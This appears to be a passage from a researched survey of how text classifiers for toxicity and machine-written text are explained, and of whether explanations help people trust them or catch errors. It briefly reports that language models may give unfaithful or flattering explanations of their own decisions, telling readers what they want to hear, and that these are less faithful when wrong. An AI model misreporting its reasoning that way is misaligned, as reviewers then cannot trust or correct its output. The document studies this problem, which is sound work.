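The invented classifier from the previous section gave "not stupid" a toxicity score of 0.3, so it labeled the phrase acceptable. If its confidence in "acceptable" is one minus the toxicity score, that confidence is 0.7 for the whole phrase, 0.1 for "stupid" alone and 0.9 for "not" alone.

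| Word highlighted as the reason for "acceptable" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |
| "stupid" | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Both measures favour "not", which is the right answer for this classifier.

Highlights can become much more plausible without scoring better on comprehensiveness. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training hate speech classifiers on words that human annotators had marked. On English posts, one method's highlights scored 0.12 for overlap with the annotators' choices and another's scored 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Both scored 0.42 for comprehensiveness, though sufficiency improved from 0.16 to about zero. In a different comparison, on Portuguese comments, overlap and comprehensiveness rose together, so the two aren't opposed. Human highlights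 are also an unreliable standard, since the annotators of the English posts agreed only moderately about which words to mark.

Deletion tests give the classifier text that nobody would write, which is the main objection to them. The classifier's confidence may fall because the sentence is broken, regardless of which words are missing. A developer can exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a component that recognises whether the input is a whole text or one with pieces cut out, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. On a set of questions about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on whole texts stayed at 58.2 out of 100. Without the added component, LIME's highlights scored 0.16. A vendor's high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence unless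 someone outside the company has examined the classifier.

Deleting words to test an explanation is especially problematic for detectors of machine-written text. Language models rarely leave words out by accident, as people do, so the gap itself may count as a sign of human authorship.

### Three explanation methods on three detectors

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran the most thorough test of explanations for such detectors in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They applied SHAP, LIME and Anchor to 305 short documents, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. The documents answered questions or described topics in fields such as finance, medicine and computer science.

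The three detectors date from 2019 to 2023 and are much weaker than today's commercial ones. A detector by Guo and colleagues, trained on the same collection of texts, labelled 99% of the documents correctly. One by Solaiman and colleagues, trained on output from the older GPT-2, labelled 92% correctly. DetectGPT, which needs no training examples, labelled 74% correctly in a cut-down version that the researchers used to save time.

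The explanations were slow to generate. A LIME explanation took about 30 seconds for each of the two trained detectors and about seven minutes for DetectGPT. Anchor often failed to finish one document within an hour, so the researchers tested a weakened version, with its reliability target lowered to 75% and its sampling limited.

#### The pointing game

The pointing game avoids deletion. The researchers cut up the documents and spliced random sentences, some human and some machine-written, into hybrid documents. If a detector labels a hybrid "machine", its evidence probably lies in the machine-written sentences. An explanation scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from one of those. (For Anchor, which doesn't rank words, the score is the share of words in its rule that come from the right kind of sentence.)

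SHAP scored 0.692 and Anchor 0.589, while random word scores got 0.565. LIME scored 0.546, no better than the random scores. The random scores were above 0.5, probably because a hybrid tends to contain more text of the class the detector assigns to it.

The results behind these averages vary widely between detectors. SHAP scored 0.812 on Guo's detector but only 0.631 on Solaiman's. LIME was significantly worse than random on Solaiman's detector but nearly matched SHAP on DetectGPT. A good result for SHAP on one detector therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The game also assumes that a detector responds to the right kind of sentence, which is safer to assume when the detector is right 99% of the time than when it is right 74% of the time.

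#### Deletion and repeat runs

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a deletion test, masking the ten words each method ranked highest. For the stability tests, they measured agreement between explanations on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Average over the three detectors | Random | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing-game accuracy | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
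| Accuracy lost after masking ten words, in points | 51.2 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| Agreement across five runs on one text | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Agreement after a small edit to the text | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |

The second row covers the documents that the detectors originally labelled correctly. Masking ten random words did as much damage as masking the ten that SHAP ranked highest. As the objection to deletion would predict, ten gaps anywhere in a document of 50 to 150 words are enough to disrupt these detectors. The test is therefore weak evidence of which method is faithful, and it seems fairer to give the pointing game more weight.

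The last two rows concern stability. When LIME and Anchor were each run five times on the same document, their explanations barely agreed from one run to the next. A student who asked to see the evidence again could find different words highlighted under the same verdict. SHAP gave identical explanations every time for the two trained detectors, and its average is lower only because DetectGPT's own output varies between runs. However, this version of SHAP follows a fixed procedure that always repeats its results, so its consistency doesn't show that its explanations are accurate.

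In the more demanding small-edit test, a language model replaced one word or word fragment in the document, and the researchers kept only edits that left the label unchanged. SHAP's explanations stayed much the same for the two trained detectors (0.90 and 0.81) but not for DetectGPT (0.08).

The researchers also tested the opposite, whether an explanation changes when it should. They removed the end of a document and had a language model write new endings until the detector's label flipped. Only the ending had changed, so it must have caused the flip, and an explanation should give it more weight than the beginning. SHAP did so in 77% of cases, LIME in 59% and Anchor in 29%, compared with half for random scores.

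#### Can people predict the detector?

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a classifier's output on new texts after seeing explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 computer science students in March and April 2024. Each student worked with one detector and one of three explanation methods, with twelve students per method.

The students first studied a set of documents with the detector's labels, then guessed which labels it would give to a second set. Next they saw the first set again with explanations and guessed the labels of the second set again. They had to predict the detector's label even if they thought it was wrong. The researchers made the task easier by pairing documents with similar explanations, so that what students learned from one might apply to the other.

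| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | Agreed that they understood the decision (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 3.06 |

LIME made students almost ten percentage points worse at predicting the detector's output, a statistically significant drop. The changes for SHAP and Anchor were not statistically significant. Yet the students rated LIME highest on all three questions about usefulness, including whether the explanations would help them in the next round.

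This is the clearest evidence that people can like an explanation that misleads them, but it comes from one small study. LIME lowered accuracy for all three detectors, but with four students in each group, none of the three drops was significant on its own. Every group had seen explanations before the second round of guesses, so the effect of practice is unknown, though practice seems more likely to raise accuracy than to lower it. LIME also showed only ten words, while SHAP coloured every word, and a short list may simply be easier to like.

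SHAP did best in most of the automated tests but gave people no clear advantage. One reason may be that the relevant features of machine-written text are hard to see. A reader who learns that a film review classifier reacts to "awful" can apply that to the next review, but slight differences in how often a writer uses common words are harder to apply. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but recommend SHAP for people inspecting a model or a dataset.

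### What developers can learn from attributions

Developers can use an imperfect explanation more safely than reviewers, because developers can look for patterns across many texts and then test those patterns. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took the first step, looking for patterns, with a toxicity classifier they had trained on comments from news websites. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but 118 of its 314 toxic flags were wrong.

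Dhara and Sheth then applied SHAP and integrated gradients to selected comments. SHAP put most of the weight on a few words, usually insults. In some wrongly flagged comments, it highlighted a single swear word or political term, which suggests that the classifier reacted to the word and missed the context. Integrated gradients spread the weight over more of the comment. Dhara and Sheth found this method more sensitive to context but harder to read. In one comment that the classifier correctly and confidently passed as non-toxic, the highest-scoring tokens included "away", "war", "to" and "http".

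A moderator would probably find SHAP's highlights more convincing because they look like the words a person would choose, but they are not necessarily more faithful to the classifier. Dhara and Sheth chose to study individual cases and calculated no measure of faithfulness, so their comparison can't establish which method's explanations are more accurate. It does show that a moderator's impression of why a comment was flagged depends partly on which method the developer installed.

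In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues used SHAP to find out why detectors of machine-written text fail on new material. They built detectors from 30 measurable features of a document, such as the number of paragraphs and the variety of sentence lengths, so their SHAP scores apply to these features and not to words. One detector had an F1 of 96.9 out of 100 on the collection it was trained on, which was mostly essays, news and fiction, but only 67.2 on a second, more varied collection.

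The SHAP results suggested why. In the first collection, the most influential feature was the variety of grammatical word types. A detector trained on the second collection relied most on the number of paragraphs, then on how well the text compresses as a file. The machine-written texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17. It wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the analysis, and these also had a median of one paragraph.

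The software counts paragraphs by looking for line breaks. If a student pasted an essay into a form that removes line breaks, the essay would look more like machine writing, even though its words were the same. A developer would not have found this defect from accuracy figures.

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of each collection rather than general features of machine writing. The change in SHAP scores couldn't establish this alone, because many of the features overlap and two detectors could pick up the same signal through different ones. But the detectors also failed erratically on new material, and together the two findings are strong evidence for the conclusion. The best detector trained on the first collection missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best trained on the second missed 3% and 18%,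 respectively.

### Scores that match the classifier and words that match the scores

Prose is easier to read than 30 feature scores, so some systems have a language model describe the scores in a paragraph. This adds a second possible source of error, because the language model may misdescribe scores that may already be inaccurate about the classifier.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, present a detector of machine-written text that calculates 22 features of a text and passes them to a classifier made of many small decision trees. A version of SHAP for decision trees then scores each feature's contribution, and Google's Gemma 4 language model turns the strongest contributions into a short explanation.

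To test the prose, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues gave two other language models 500 of these explanations along with the scores behind them. One judge rated 98.6% of the explanations faithful. The other rated 94.5% faithful, excluding 46 cases where its answer was unusable. But the two judges rarely rated the same explanations unfaithful, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The more lenient judge was a Gemma model, as was the model that wrote the explanations.

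"Faithful" here means that the prose matches the scores, so an explanation that accurately reported misleading scores would pass. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues checked the scores and found that the contributions add up almost exactly to the classifier's output. This is a useful check on the software but a weak test of faithfulness, because many different sets of contributions have the same sum. In the "not stupid" example, +0.5 and −0.3 add up to the required 0.2, but so do +0.1 and +0.1, which would be nonsense.

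NOTAI.AI's explanations are also shallower than they look, because the second most influential of its 22 features is the score from another detector, a neural network. An explanation can accurately report that this score was high and pushed the result towards "AI" without showing what in the text made it high. On its own, the neural network gave more than a quarter of human texts a score of at least 0.5.

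NOTAI.AI also lets users subtract a feature's contribution and see an adjusted probability, with a warning that this isn't what the classifier would output without the feature. In the "not stupid" example, the Shapley value of "not" is −0.3, so subtracting it from the phrase's score of 0.3 gives 0.6. The classifier's actual score without "not" is 0.9.

An explanation that is faithful at both steps may still describe a wrong classification. NOTAI.AI wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts in its main test, about 5%, and it can explain those flags as fluently as the correct ones. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did no user study, and they say their results don't show whether the interface improves anyone's judgment.

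### Whether a language model's stated reasoning reflects its decision

When one language model both flags a post and writes the explanation, there are no scores to compare with the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt these explanations. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the label, without access to information about how it produced the label. It may also make things up or tell readers what they are likely to want to hear. Asking for an explanation can itself change the label, as reasoning did in NVIDIA's moderation model.

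Deletion tests don't work well for free-text explanations. An explanation such as "this mocks refugees by pretending to praise them" doesn't identify which words to delete, so researchers have tried other approaches.

#### Asking the model to stand by its reasons

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' toxicity judgments are consistent with the reasons they generate. They prompted four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to judge whether texts from five toxicity collections were toxic and to give reasons. They then put those reasons back into a new prompt. For texts the model had labelled toxic, the prompt asked whether each reason was enough by itself to justify the label. For texts labelled non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were still enough.

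The models' initial reasons looked plausible, but the models were generally poor at upholding them, and some later replies were irrelevant. This suggests that the models had not used those reasons as firm premises for their labels.

Mothilal and colleagues hold that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient, since one violation is enough. This standard is debatable because a single rule can have more than one condition. For example, a rule against comparing a protected group to animals requires both a reference to a protected group and a comparison to animals. Both are good reasons for flagging a text, but neither is sufficient alone, and a model whose output correctly reflected this would score lower. Consistency also differs from faithfulness, because a model's output could consistently support an invented reason.

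*HateXScore* (2026) tested explanations of hate speech labels more directly, checking among other things whether the quoted evidence affected the decision. Almost all the models stated a clear decision on posts with explicit hate, but only some of their reasons were both causally grounded and in line with the policy. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, did best.

#### Asking the model to change its own mind

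A model that understands its own decision should be able to edit a text so that the label changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to do this with the smallest possible edit, then had each model label its edited text afresh. The tasks were judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

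The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence first and then edit it. The edits became smaller and closer to the human choices, but they changed the label less often, so the explanations looked better while describing the model less accurately. An operator who adds "first identify the offending words" to a moderation prompt might get the same result, although the researchers did not test moderation.

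A successful edit is only partial evidence that an explanation matches the classifier. It shows that the edit is enough to change the label, but other edits may also have worked.

#### Using the explanation to predict the model

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who ran a kind of forward simulation with language models in place of people. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge from a patient's profile whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

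gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If they are right, a moderation model's own explanation of a flag is better evidence about it than a second model's explanation.

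Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The newest models had fewer such failures than the smallest ones, but among the commercial models, larger ones did not clearly do better.

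These results are compatible with the students' failure to predict detectors with SHAP. Most of the questions Mayne and colleagues used had a short list of named features, such as age and type of chest pain, and a sentence can state a rule about those fairly exactly. Rules about posts are harder to state exactly, and the predictions in that study came from language models, not human moderators. No comparable test has measured how well people can predict a moderation model from its written reasons.

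#### Reasons for wrong labels

Reviewers most need a faithful explanation when the label is wrong, but there are signs that models' written explanations may be less faithful in those cases. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were fluent and took little computing, but they were only weakly faithful, and sometimes less so when the model's answer was wrong. Post-hoc methods were considerably more reliable but took much more computing.

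In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated a hate speech system's written explanations. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation tended to include extra detail supporting the label, some of it irrelevant. The raters also noted that explanations occasionally exaggerated how toxic a text was. A moderator who took extra detail as a sign of a careful decision would put the most trust in some of the wrong flags.

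## Experiments that ask people how much they trust the classifier

In the forward simulation experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, students gave their highest ratings to the explanations that made them worse at predicting the detector's output. Many researchers still evaluate explanations by asking people for their opinions, often about how much they trust the classifier.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

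Participants usually work with a classifier for a while and then rate how far they agree with a list of statements, and the researchers average the ratings into one score. Moritz Körber's 2018 questionnaire has 19 statements. Some are about the system, such as how reliable and predictable it seems, and others are about its developers. The rest are about how familiar participants are with automated systems and how readily they trust such systems in general. An explanation can hardly change those last two, so averaging all 19 ratings probably makes its effect look smaller than it is. Other researchers use a single statement about trusting the prediction, which avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on the wording.

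People's trust scores cannot show whether the classifier deserves their trust, and they predict behaviour poorly. Researchers who measured both stated trust and behaviour have found only a weak correlation between them. People also find it hard to rate their trust in a single output separately from their estimate of its accuracy, so a trust questionnaire may partly measure rough guesses about accuracy.

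### Nine versions of one moderation tool

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied a classifier's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. Of the 327 people recruited, 286 gave usable answers. Participants imagined that they ran the social media accounts of a company with a teenage and young adult audience. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were in fact the same ones, this time seeing the classifier's labels, and filled in Körber's questionnaire.

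Each participant saw one of three classifiers. The first, a neural network, labelled 97% of test tweets correctly. The second, a simpler classifier deliberately weakened by the researchers, labelled 76% correctly. The third was the same kind of neural network as the first but was trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. All three are primitive by today's standards, but this matters less here than in a test of detection, because the researchers chose the accuracy levels on purpose.

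Each explanation highlighted four words in a tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 to 15 words. One group saw faithful highlights, meaning words that had influenced the label. Another saw four words picked at random, and a third saw only the label. The researchers checked the highlights with a version of the sufficiency test, running each classifier on the highlighted words alone. The classifiers repeated their original label for at least 97% of the tweets in the experiment when given the faithful words, and for 64% to 74% when given random words.

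The average trust scores were as follows:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.21 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.95 |

None of the explanations raised trust at any level of accuracy. When the classifier was 76% accurate, faithful highlights made no difference and random ones lowered trust. At 97% accuracy, both kinds lowered it. At 3%, trust was low whatever people saw.

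*Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the standard deviations needed to judge the size of these effects. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. Trust in the 97% classifier fell by 0.68 standard deviations with faithful highlights and 0.63 with random ones. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Without explanations, trust in the best classifier was 1.85 standard deviations higher than in the worst.

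The drop at 97% is less certain than the drop at 76%. Each group had only 30 to 38 people. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.01 for each of the two drops at 97%, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.0056, set to allow for its many comparisons. The p-value for the drop at 76% is well below that threshold. The paper itself used a rank-based test, which can give somewhat different results.

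Papenmeier and colleagues also conclude that a good explanation cannot make people trust a bad classifier. Their evidence is narrow. The bad classifier got about 14 of 15 tweets wrong, and the researchers had kept only tweets on which all the original annotators agreed, so its errors were easy to see. They also didn't test explanations that looked sensible but were unfaithful to the classifier, as the thesis acknowledges.

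### Why would a faithful explanation lower trust?

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the drop at 97% to an "expectation mismatch". People assume that a classifier reasons roughly as a person would, and if it labels tweets correctly without giving reasons, they see nothing to contradict this. Highlights disappoint them by revealing statistical patterns where they expected human reasons. The researchers suggest that at 76%, people have already seen three or four mistakes and are paying more attention. Faithful highlights then give some hint of why the classifier went wrong, which makes up for the disappointment, while random highlights add nonsensical explanations to the mistakes.

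The account fits the results at 76% fairly well. At that level, people who saw random highlights also rated their understanding of the classifier lower, at 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for those who saw no highlights and 3.82 for those who saw faithful ones.

The idea that odd-looking words disappointed people fits the results less well at 97%. If it were right, random words should have disappointed people more than faithful ones, but the two groups' trust scores were the same. The idea might still hold, because four random words from a short tweet will often include the telling one.

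The design of the 76% classifier raises another difficulty. The researchers weakened it by giving every word a weight of +1 or −1, so a slur counted no more than any other word that leaned towards "offensive". For the faithful highlights, software picked four words at random from those that supported the label. Many of these highlights must have looked strange, yet they did not reduce trust. For that to happen, the benefit of seeing why the classifier erred would have to cancel out the disappointment almost exactly, and the researchers measured neither.

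The difference that this account is meant to explain may be due to chance. Faithful highlights lowered trust by 0.31 points when the classifier was 97% accurate and did not lower it at 76%, but in groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The safest reading is that nonsensical highlights reduce trust in a mediocre classifier, and that faithful highlights have either no effect or a moderately negative one.

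In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured expectations directly, but in hiring rather than text flagging. In their experiment, 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of a system that scored three correctly and three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how each qualification had affected the score. Trust was 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale for the correct scores. In a statistical analysis, people's answers about whether the score was what they had expected accounted for this whole difference.

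That supports what the account says about accuracy, that people lose trust when a classifier's output surprises them, but not what it says about explanations. The researchers had designed the charts for the wrong scores so that anyone who compared them with the CV would notice the error, but the charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw the charts felt they understood the system better and stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw no charts.

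In the tweet experiment, too, participants' behaviour did not match their stated trust. At 97% accuracy, the group without explanations reported the most trust. But among participants who saw that classifier make a mistake, one of 23 without explanations switched from a correct label to its wrong one, compared with four of 14 with faithful highlights. These numbers are too small to be conclusive. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) returned to the relationship between trust, accuracy and explanations in *It's Complicated*, which other researchers now cite as evidence that stated trust poorly predicts reliance.

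### Explained moderation, with and without feedback

Designers of moderation tools have tended to ask more broadly whether people like the tool. Wright (2022), in *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, summarises a project by Christian Meske and Enrico Bunde, who built an interface that explains hate speech flags to moderators. They revised it over three rounds, and in the second, nearly 200 people rated how useful and easy to use it seemed and whether they would use it. Most practitioners found the interface useful, and Wright reports that explanations can help with trustworthiness. But ratings of usefulness and intention to use measure acceptance rather than trust. A moderator might use a tool whose labels she doesn't trust because it puts the worst posts at the top of the queue.

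An online evaluation with 344 people, published in 2025, tested a related tool, a disinformation detector that showed confidence scores, visual explanations and details of the misleading content. These features did not in themselves raise trust, and they sometimes made people less certain.

Some interfaces let reviewers give feedback on the classifier's label and its explanation. In an experiment reported in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people checked Wikipedia discussion comments that the Detoxify classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment, and a bar chart showed their weights. Participants could change the label, adjust a word's weight or add words that LIME had left out.

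The study tested whether some kinds of people trust the classifier more than others. Trust was unrelated to age, gender, experience with AI or any of five personality traits, though age and openness were related to how well people actually understood the system. Platforms therefore have little reason to design separate explanations for different personalities. The study could not show whether highlighting or feedback raises trust, because every participant had both.

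Two other experiments, on a simple text classification task, did vary explanations and feedback separately. People who saw explanations of a poor classifier but had no way to give feedback were frustrated, presumably because they could see what was wrong but couldn't correct it. Asking people for detailed feedback on the features a good classifier used, without showing them an explanation, lowered their trust.

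In the same experiments, people generally expected the classifier to improve, even if they gave it no feedback. Those who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement. Most of the classifiers described so far learn nothing from a reviewer's correction until a developer retrains them. A "disagree" button could therefore raise trust by suggesting that the mistake won't happen again, even though the classifier will keep making it.

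### Ten people and two articles

Developers of detectors for machine-written text often cite a small user study as evidence that people trust the detectors' explanations. *IPAD* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that predicts a prompt that could have produced a text, has a language model write a new text from that prompt, and compares the two texts. If the texts are similar enough, the detector labels the original as machine-written. The user sees the predicted prompt and the new text as evidence.

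Ten participants tried IPAD on one human-written and one machine-written article and compared it with three online detectors. They then rated IPAD from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For trust, one person gave it a 3, seven a 4 and two a 5. Chen and colleagues conclude that IPAD enhances trust.

The small sample makes the result imprecise. If nine of ten people give a rating of 4 or 5, the share in a larger population could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The study also has two problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Participants rated only IPAD, so there are no trust scores for the other three detectors to compare it with. And with only two articles, the study can't show whether people would have trusted IPAD less after it wrongly flagged someone's writing.

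IPAD's evidence might be most persuasive in such a case. If a student writes a conventional essay on a set question, IPAD could guess the question correctly, and a language model's answer might well make the same standard points. A teacher who saw the two essays side by side could take the resemblance as proof that a model wrote the student's essay, although any competent answer would resemble both.

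### When an explanation needs explaining

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports the clearest recent rise in stated trust, though its task was not text flagging. The study showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explained predictions about matters such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw all seven twice, once with and once without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Half saw the versions with written explanations first. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether they understood how the model making the prediction worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

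With the written explanations, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to report the largest gains in trust. In Truss and colleagues' analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point effect on trust.

This pattern suggests that people trust a model more because they feel they understand it, but Truss and colleagues note that their analysis does not establish a cause. Each person gave both ratings while looking at the same page, so someone who simply liked the text might have rated both higher. The researchers also didn't test whether people actually understood the models any better.

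The written explanations also mentioned improvements in accuracy, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include them where the original studies reported them. In the circuit board example, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them read the heatmap. The circuit board scenario had one of the two largest gains in trust.

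Only one of the seven scenarios involved text. It coloured words in a short biography to explain a prediction of the person's job, which closely resembles the highlighting in a moderation tool. Trust rose by only 0.14 points in this scenario, which was not statistically significant. People also said they understood this scenario best, so a written explanation may have had little to add. Moderators who see an insult highlighted in red probably don't need a written explanation of the colours either.

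### Whether trust followed accuracy

Trust followed accuracy in the tweet experiment. Every version of the 97% classifier scored higher on trust than any version of the 76% one, and every version of the 76% one scored higher than any version of the 3% one. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) similarly found that, for machine learning models in general, a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both usually affected trust more than the confidence reported for its predictions.

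People's ratings may have reflected their general approval of a classifier more than separate judgments of its qualities. In the tweet experiment, the 3% classifier was as predictable as the 97% classifier because it gave the opposite label. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its labels and been right almost every time. Yet without explanations, people rated the 3% classifier 2.1 for predictability and the 97% classifier 3.2.

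Trusting a classifier as a whole also helps a reviewer less than doubting the particular flag that is wrong. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* compares explanations by GPT models with those from an older language model, BERT, on collections of hate speech and trolling. People rated the GPT explanations higher on all three of the study's scales, by roughly half to two thirds of a standard deviation. But when the label was wrong, people's trust was still 96% to 98% of what it was when the label was right. They also could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

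The results may differ from those of the tweet experiment because mistakes were easier to see in the tweets. Papenmeier and colleagues used only tweets with undisputed labels, and participants had already labelled the same tweets themselves. In the hiring experiment, where the right answer was less obvious, scores that were 40% too low reduced perceived accuracy only from 2.72 to 2.51 out of 5. Fluent reasons may make mistakes even harder to notice, while random highlights draw attention to them.

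Stated trust therefore seems to rise when a text makes people feel they understand the classifier, and to fall when they notice its mistakes or see that its reasons make no sense. A platform could learn from surveying its moderators that a classifier is generally poor. But the survey would be a bad way to find out whether a new explanation helps them spot wrong flags on borderline posts, because they may trust those flags almost as much as correct ones.

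## Experiments on catching errors with highlighted words

To test whether explanations help people catch wrong flags, researchers must have people judge posts with known answers, including some the classifier gets wrong, and score their decisions. The most direct test of this kind for highlighting is *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020).

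### A sample full of mistakes

In August 2018, 480 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) each read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They guessed what share of other readers would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges: 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%. Carton and colleagues had already asked 108 other workers whether they found the comments toxic, with 54 workers rating each comment, and used these ratings to determine the correct answers. Each correct guess earned five cents on top of a fixed payment.

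Moderators also have to judge a post by an outside standard and set aside their own reaction to it, though their standard is the written policy rather than a guess about what other people think.

The classifier scored each comment using only the words it selected, which the screen showed in red. It had learned to select all the toxic words, so comments it scored as harmless usually had little or no red.

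The classifier chose the right band for 86% of the full collection of comments. Carton and colleagues deliberately chose an atypical sample, in which the classifier had put half the comments in the wrong band according to the collection's original labels. When judged against the new opinions, the classifier was right on only 37.5% of the sample. Workers with no help were right on 54.4%.

The sample includes so many errors because, when a classifier is more accurate than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to accept its labels can appear to help. Here, a worker who copied every label would have dropped from 54.4% to 37.5% accuracy, so the harm from such an explanation would have been visible.

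This makes the design less realistic. Workers read in the instructions that the classifier was "not entirely reliable" and could soon see this for themselves, so they may have been more sceptical than people who use a good classifier. Still, the many false flags in the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues suggest that moderators can also face unreliable classifiers.

### What highlighting changed

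Carton and colleagues divided the workers into six groups of 80. Besides full highlighting, they tested a partial version that marked only the most toxic passage and a keyword version that used a separate, simpler classifier to mark toxic words regardless of context.

| What workers saw with the comment | Right band | Same band as classifier | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
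| Nothing | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlighting | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Label | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Label, full highlighting | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Label, partial highlighting | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Label, keyword highlighting | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |
| (Classifier alone) | 0.375 | 1 | 0.396 | 0.229 | – |

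The paper counts a band that is too low as a false negative and one that is too high as a false positive. In every row, the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the accuracy add up to one, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all answers, not of just the toxic or just the acceptable comments.

Adding full highlighting to the label made almost no difference to accuracy (0.525 and 0.524) or to agreement with the classifier (0.535 and 0.533). The label itself raised agreement by ten percentage points, making workers more accurate where the classifier was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Highlighting didn't help them tell these cases apart. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a benefit of a point or two.

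Highlighting did save time, cutting the average from 11.87 seconds per comment with the label alone to 9.95, or about half an hour over a thousand comments. But workers who saw neither label nor highlighting took 10.16 seconds, so highlighting only offset the delay caused by the label. Carton and colleagues think the label slows people down because they have to reconcile it with their own opinion. A platform might welcome the faster pace, but a reviewer may need the extra time to catch a mistake. The researchers suggest that showing no explanation may be better where time doesn't matter.

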